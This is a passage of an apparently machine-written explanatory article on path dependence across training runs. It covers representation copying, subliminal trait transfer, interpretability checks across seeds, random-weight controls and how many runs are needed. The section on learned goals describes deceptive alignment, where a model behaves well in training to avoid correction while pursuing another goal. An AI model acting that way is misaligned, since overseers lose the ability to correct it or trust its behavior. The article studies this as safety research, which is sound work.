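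A run's performance under the penalty also predicts how much its representation helps another run better than its performance after ordinary fine-tuning does. Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 runs, one at a time, into the same poor run. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.70 with how well each source run generalized under the penalty. But in a smaller test with 29 source runs, the gains did not correlate positively with the source runs' performance after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). So a run can have a useful representation and still generalize badly after ordinary fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning spoils the representation.

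These experiments are good evidence that the representation affects fine-tuning, since changing the representation changes the result, while matching the outputs does not. They don't identify which property of the representation matters. Several summaries of the map's geometry, including how well a readout fitted on one region works on the other, had correlations with the scores of at most 0.16. Copying raised the two poor runs' scores only to about 0.28, while the best runs scored at least 0.40. A model trained on ordinary text has no single correct map for a researcher to supply, so the strongest intervention has no direct equivalent there.

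### The replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million and 410 million weights. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on text that gives each person's city and each city's country. For 240 of the people, the text also gives the person's country, which takes two steps to infer from the other facts. They then tested the models on the countries of the other 160 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger size.

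In the worst of the smaller models, copying the layer-10 activations of a stronger seed raised the score from 0.22 to 0.40. The control, which held the model to its own activations, scored 0.26. At the larger size, copying from layers 20 and 22 beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from early layers added nothing, and a preliminary trial at layers 8 and 12 of the larger model never beat the control. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the layer and the strength of the copying term.

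At the larger size, Yang and Park chose the source models by their scores under the penalty. One source model scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest recipient, yet copying its deep layers raised that recipient to between 0.47 and 0.51. This source model may have had a good representation that ordinary fine-tuning spoils, as in the world of cities. But pulling a model toward any other seed's activations might also help, since even poor source runs brought some improvement in that world. Copying from a Pythia seed that does badly under both kinds of fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations. Two of the ten larger models are the runs that van der Wal and colleagues identified as unstable. If the weak recipients were among them, the experiment repaired failed pretraining runs and is less informative about ordinary differences between seeds.

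### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copying a model's behavior failed to transfer its ability to generalize, but it can transfer other properties, even when the copied outputs seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, they tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes starts to favor cats too, although the sequences contain no reference to cats.

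Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and a short calculation suggests why a shared start would help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes with each weight at that point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

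Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So a small step moves the student in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever inputs it trains on. This isn't guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights, because its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared start is necessary, because the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially random and two models would share it only if they started out very similar.

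Later evidence contradicts the claim that a shared start is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with Pythia and OLMo models that shared some parts of their pretraining and not others. The released Pythia variants that were meant to differ only in their initial weights have the same initial weights, so Tang and colleagues trained two replacements. They measured how likely the student was to name the teacher's favorite animal, relative to control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

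| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, initial weights but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
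| OLMo, training text but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, far more often than expected by chance. Sharing the initial weights made it much stronger in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. However, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much fine-tuning that the student became worse at modeling language.

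When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. Transfer may work differently in this case, because the teacher's output can include probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the training objective, and transfer dropped sharply.

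It is still unclear how much of the link between numbers and animals is specific to one seed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing this direction while the teacher generated its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences by drawing each number independently, at the frequency with which the teacher had used it. These sequences preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Two Pythia runs might therefore respond similarly to simple frequencies but differently to longer patterns, although nobody has tested this directly.

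Yang and Park cited the need for a shared starting point as a parallel to their result, in which copying behavior between seeds transferred nothing useful. That parallel is now weaker, because a preference for an animal can pass between seeds through outputs alone, while the ability to generalize could not in their experiments.

### Path dependence and learned goals

Hebbar and Hubinger introduced path dependence in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* because they were concerned about the goals that future AI systems might learn. One model might pursue the goal its developers intended. Another might pursue a different goal but behave well during training to avoid correction, which is called deceptive alignment. If both perform equally well on the training objective, their behavior can't reveal which one training has produced. As *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* explains,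 one must instead consider the inductive biases of gradient descent, meaning its tendency to find some equally good models rather than others.

Hebbar and Hubinger argue that the way to reason about this depends on how much the details of training matter:

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a safety check halfway through training remain valid? | Probably, because early structure persists | Perhaps not, because later changes can replace that structure |
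| Can early interventions shape the final model? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Will laboratories with slightly different procedures get similar models? | Not reliably | Yes |
| Can a general preference, such as for small circuits, predict the result? | No, the order of learning matters | Possibly |

High path dependence therefore makes it easier to inspect or correct a model's goals early, but harder to rely on results from another laboratory. Hebbar and Hubinger assume that these properties usually occur together, but acknowledge that this is unproven. Hubinger has separately argued that training favors deceptive alignment whether path dependence is high or low. On that view, path dependence affects how one should reason about the risk more than whether the risk exists.

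In replies to the post, one commenter doubted that a single answer holds for all of machine learning, and suggested treating path dependence as a property of each training process that developers can choose. That commenter also thought low path dependence would be especially hard to prove, because it would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Another pointed out that induction heads form at about the same point in training across many model sizes, which suggests low path dependence. But Trott compared Pythia seeds and found that related heads can form on the same schedule in different layers, so similar timing doesn't imply that training runs produce the same result.

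Two commenters also debated what agreement between runs can prove. One expected almost no path dependence in current architectures because training results replicate so well. The other replied with the example of a small network trained on toy data. Penalizing the weights for the first 100 steps gave it a different decision boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. Random seeds might almost never produce that boundary, even though a simple early intervention did. The first commenter accepted the point but wouldn't call it path dependence.

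A seed sweep measures how much solutions vary under ordinary randomness. They can vary much more under a deliberate intervention. For example, in the two-weight model with e = 0, every run that starts near (0, 0) ends near (0.5, 0.5), so a seed sweep would find almost no variation. But if we penalize w₁ for the first few steps, the weights move apart, and later training never removes the difference.

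Hebbar and Hubinger also ask whether a model's final properties are easier to predict from the middle of its own training or from another run. The experiments with cities answer this fairly directly for one case. Yang and Park fine-tuned each run from the earlier checkpoint where all the runs had equal loss, and the scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. A run's score didn't help predict the score of another run that shared only its initial weights or only its data order. Both results suggest high path dependence, although even the earliest of these checkpoints came more than a third of the way through training. Adding the missing relations late in training also didn't repair the models with separate maps, which is further evidence of path dependence. But this late training was much shorter than pretraining, so its length may matter as well as its timing.

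Other studies point toward low path dependence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. Different learning schedules made little difference, and the remaining gaps between runs shrank as the researchers evaluated more responses. All the schedules started from a pretrained model, so this comparison would not show the effects of differences in pretraining. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe trained networks on modular addition, digit recognition and a physics problem, either through steady learning or through grokking. Both paths led to the same features, but the networks differed by up to a factor of ten in how compactly they encoded those features.

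The grammar experiment is perhaps the closest to the question about goals. Two rules fit the question examples equally well, and the seed helped determine which rule a model applied when the two gave different answers. But a grammatical rule isn't a goal, and none of these experiments tested whether a model pursues an aim across different situations. Most of them also used training data that was fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its early behavior affects what it learns from later. Another commenter on the post expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems.

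## How can an interpretability finding be tested across training runs?

An engineer who wants to know why one deployed model refuses certain requests doesn't need a second training run, because the question is about a single set of weights and evidence from other weights can't settle it. The engineer should still vary the prompts and the interpretability tool's random seed, since either can change the answer even when the model is fixed. A claim such as "transformers learn modular addition as rotation" does require more training runs, because it covers models that nobody has examined.

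Trott's terms for this difference are idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Questions of the two kinds can sound identical. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, which means identifying the training examples that caused a behavior. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained, while others estimate how each example affected this particular model. The results can differ because examples that come late in a run have more influence on it.

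Testing across seeds is enough only for a claim about one architecture trained on one dataset. A claim about language models in general also requires testing other architectures and other training text, including text that isn't mostly English. A company that builds a probe for one model and then uses it to monitor the model's retrained successor is relying on a claim about two runs, even if it cares only about the deployed model.

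### What can correspond between two models

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns. The paper reports them as heads 1 and 2. Nobody should expect heads 1 and 2 to do this in another run, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model could still correspond to one in another:

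| Correspondence | What the mechanisms share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their effect | Removing these heads makes each model lose track of adjectives |
| Developmental | When they form | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer or relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | Their connections to other parts | The heads come one layer after the previous-token heads |
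| Configurational | Their place in weight or activation space | The heads' weights occupy the same region |

According to Trott, induction heads correspond across many models in the first four ways, and the fifth seems to be untested. Testing it in a transformer would require aligning the models first, because rotating the residual stream changes the weights without changing what the model computes. Trott's study of previous-token heads found that their timing agreed closely across models and their position agreed less. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it didn't establish that they have the same effect on the models' predictions.

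One objection is that function alone should decide whether two circuits are the same. Trott agrees that only function is strictly necessary but argues that the other correspondences add information. For instance, two circuits with the same function that form at different times may reveal how differences between the models affect learning. Another objection is that interpretability is idiographic, so generalization doesn't matter. Trott replies that the field has long looked for universal circuits and that its work would be far more manageable if they existed.

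Trott argues that generalization would still matter even if automated tools could eventually map the circuits of any new model quickly, because researchers would need a vocabulary for describing how the models differ. This won't persuade someone who only wants to understand the model at hand, for whom fast automated analysis might well be enough. But such analysis can't tell a developer what a model will contain before training it.

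Trott also concedes that previous-token heads are simple and that seeds of one architecture are a narrow group. Trott meant them as an easy first case, because findings that didn't generalize there would be unlikely to generalize elsewhere. Few models have public seeds or checkpoints, but a study of position or connections doesn't need the checkpoints.

### A testing procedure

A test across runs could go as follows:

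1. State the claim at a definite level: a behavior, a subspace, a component such as an attention head, or a single neuron.
2. Choose the matching rule, and what will count as success, before looking at the other runs.
3. Analyze several models, and run the interpretability tool several times on each.
4. Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights.
5. Intervene on the matched parts and check that the behavior changes as predicted.
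6. Report the result for every run, including the outliers.

The level of description chosen in step 1 largely determines how likely the claim is to hold across runs. Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level for a general theory. They cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent over training and across model sizes while the components that carried them out kept changing. But a claim can also be too broad, such as "some part of the network processes names", which would be true of almost any network.

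The matching rule in step 2 needs limits because a flexible enough rule always finds a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any neural network if the map between them may take any form. In its experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights. They also generalized to unseen test data, so checking a match on held-out inputs isn't enough. Limiting the rule to a rotation or a linear map makes false matches much less likely.

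In step 3, the similarity between repeated analyses of one model is the baseline for the similarity between models. Méloux and colleagues (2026) tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the prompts. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of SAE features across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. The hardware should also stay the same, because *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reran one GPT-2 analysis with the same code on a different GPU, and some scores on a scale from 0 to 1 changed by as much as 0.21.

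### Controls with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had not corrected for the thousands of comparisons in their analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its example, a simple probe partly predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a BERT model with random weights.

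This control matters for comparisons between runs because two untrained networks can also resemble each other. They share an architecture and process the same text, so a tool may find similar features in both. If the matching score is equally high for untrained networks, the agreement between trained ones is not evidence that they learned the same thing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies of those models. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, automatic explanations of the features scored about as well for the randomized networks as for the trained ones. But features in the randomized networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks responded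 to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A test for recurring abstract features therefore needs to measure abstractness as well as score explanations.

The control can also support a method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in the coordinates of three language models. In the untrained versions, no features passed the threshold in two of the models, and 11 passed in the third. However, the paper used only one random initialization per model. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.5 for one network and just under 0.05 for 20.

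Other controls are narrower. Randomizing a single block tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and rotating the activations tests whether it depends on particular coordinates. Several of these controls need at most one pass through the model, so they are practical for large models even when retraining isn't.

### Testing function in six runs

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) carried out much of this procedure on a transformer with 51 million weights. Xu trained it from six seeds on children's stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to recall later. For each run, Xu looked for heads whose output began to vary with the content of the text as the model learned the task. The model learned the task in all six runs, but the method picked out a different small set of heads in each.

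In the first run, the four selected heads were all in the first layer. The table shows the effect of setting heads to zero partway through training:

| Heads removed | Code words recalled | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.71 |
| The four selected heads | 15% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 85% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 13% | 3.96 |

Removing the comparison set did not do the same damage (third row), so the effect in the second row does not come from removing just any four heads in that layer. Removing the selected heads one at a time had a much smaller effect, with recall never falling below 60%, so testing the heads only individually would have underestimated their combined effect.

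In a second run, the selected heads were in the last two layers. Removing them lowered recall from 53% to 27%, while removing random heads from those layers lowered it only to 52%. The function therefore recurred in different layers. But Xu also removed the second run's four first-layer heads with the same numbers as those in the first run's circuit, and recall fell to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use those four heads.

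That would be a strange coincidence, since head numbers are arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. Perhaps the second run needs many of its first-layer heads. The experiment can't rule this out because the random control covered only the last two layers. Removing random first-layer heads in the second run would be an easy test. The paper is also inconsistent here, since the caption of a summary figure states that removing another seed's heads has no effect.

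Even a successful intervention can produce the expected output through a different pathway from the one the researcher had in mind. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* is about detecting such cases.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that a mechanism appears in a fraction p of all the runs a training procedure could produce. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs in a sample have it is pⁿ. Values of p that make this chance less than 5% are hard to reconcile with a perfect record, so the 95% lower bound on p is

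p = 0.05^(1/n)

The third column of the table gives the corresponding bound when one run lacks the mechanism. The last column gives the chance of never seeing a kind of run that occurs 5.4% of the time, which was the share of good runs in Yang and Park's 278-seed experiment.

| Runs | Lower bound if all have it | Lower bound if all but one have it | Chance of missing a 5.4% kind |
|---|---|---|---|
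| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

Five successes out of five are thus compatible with a mechanism that nearly half of all runs lack. Establishing that at least 90% of runs have it takes 29 runs without an exception, and establishing 99% takes 299. A 95% chance of seeing at least one run of the 5.4% kind requires 54 runs. These figures also assume that the matching rule never succeeds by accident. A rule that finds a match in 80% of unrelated networks will match five out of five a third of the time.

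If the finding is a number, such as how much a behavior depends on a head, researchers may want to show that it is the same in two groups of runs. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because small samples rarely find one. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend fixing a margin δ in advance and calling the groups equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. With a standard deviation of σ between runs, a standard approximation for the number of runs per group is

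n ≈ 17σ²/δ²

This gives an 80% chance of success if the groups are identical. Five or six runs per group should be enough when σ is half of δ, allowing for the small sample, but about 18 are needed when σ equals δ. In an earlier study, Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each. Given the variation between those runs, the chance of demonstrating equivalence was about 3%, and reaching 80% would have required 12 runs per method. A larger test set can't make up for too few runs, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

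An average across training runs can hide the most important result, which is how much the runs differ. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two fine-tuning runs of the 35-billion-weight model scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%, so no run scored the average of about 74%. With three runs, the researchers could say only that the true standard deviation was probably between 2.3 and 27.7 points. They estimated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect, and about 40 to detect an effect half that size. The spread between runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

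### When only one large run exists

Only a few companies could train a frontier model twice, and they are unlikely to do it 29 times. Researchers can instead test a claim on smaller models that have been publicly released with multiple seeds. These include the Pythia models, the 25 MultiBERTs, and a collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers that Knopov and Shvai used. Rivière and Trott used such seeds to check their disambiguation heads. These tests provide little evidence about mechanisms that exist only in larger models, but a trend across sizes can help. Trott found that previous-token heads form slightly earlier and become stronger in larger Pythia models, which gives some basis for predicting when they would form in an even larger one.

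Another substitute is partial reinitialization, which Zhao and colleagues used on Qwen2.5. It gives a few layers new random weights and trains the model again. If the new layers repeatedly learn the same mechanism, the rest of the network and the data probably favor it. But the layers that were kept may already determine which mechanism the new ones learn, and the experiment doesn't test whether those kept layers would be the same in a new run. If the mechanism doesn't return, the retraining may have been too short.

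Repeated fine-tuning takes less compute and gives a useful baseline for claims about what fine-tuning changes. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used SAEs trained on the original Qwen3-1.7B, one per layer, and applied them to every fine-tuned version. They recorded which pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They measured the distance between two models as one minus the Jaccard index of their sets of pairs.

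| Kind of fine-tuning | Distance from the original model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| On example answers | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| On preferences between answers, same number of steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |

Fine-tuning on example answers clearly changed the model more than a new seed did. The effect of preference training is much harder to distinguish from differences between reruns. Chen and colleagues first concluded that this effect grew with the number of training steps, but withdrew the claim after finding that they had analyzed the original model and most of the fine-tuned ones on different types of GPU. The change of GPU shifted the results by about as much as a new seed did.

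They also prove that a test with k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect is. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new seed does, the original would be like one more run, and each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. The lowest possible p-value is 0.2 with four reruns, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 reruns, all of which were further from the original than from each other. Treating the original as one more run is only approximately right, since every rerun starts from the original model.

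All these reruns share the same pretraining, so they can't show the effect of the pretraining seed, which mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed in Yang and Park's experiment.

Researchers can also try to transfer a probe or an SAE from one model to another. This often works between a model and its fine-tuned versions, because they share coordinates. Chen and colleagues found that the original model's SAE reconstructed the activations of several fine-tuned versions equally well, but their result only covers models derived from the same pretrained model. For a separately pretrained model, researchers would first have to learn a linear map between the two sets of activations, preferably on text unrelated to the probed concept, and then apply the old probe unchanged. Even a successful transfer doesn't show that either model uses the information. If the models also differ in size or data,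 a failed transfer can't be attributed to the seed.

### Training models to agree

Developers could instead change training so that fewer solutions tie. Weight decay made attention heads more stable in the small models of Bali and colleagues, with little effect on perplexity, and the learning rule can determine how widely a solution spreads over neurons. For SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, which requires training several dictionaries. Copying the activations of a chosen run, as Yang and Park did, narrows the options most because it selects a particular solution. If such methods worked at scale, a circuit or probe checked in one run would be more likely to remain valid in the next.

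It is unknown how much making training runs agree would impair large models, but small experiments suggest that the harm could be substantial. When Yang and Park limited how fast representations could change during fine-tuning, many models could no longer learn the task. Models that agree also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions helps less, and one model is less useful for checking another.

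Agreement that comes from a penalty, as in the two-weight model, is also weaker evidence about the data. Removing the penalty and training again would show how much of the agreement depends on it. Shi and colleagues propose comparing SAEs trained with and without weight decay. They expect regularization and initialization to affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on the subspaces that contain them.

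Someone also has to decide which solution the models should share. Most of Yang and Park's 278 runs generalized badly, so making every run resemble the typical one would have eliminated nearly all the models that generalized well, as well as the disagreement between runs.
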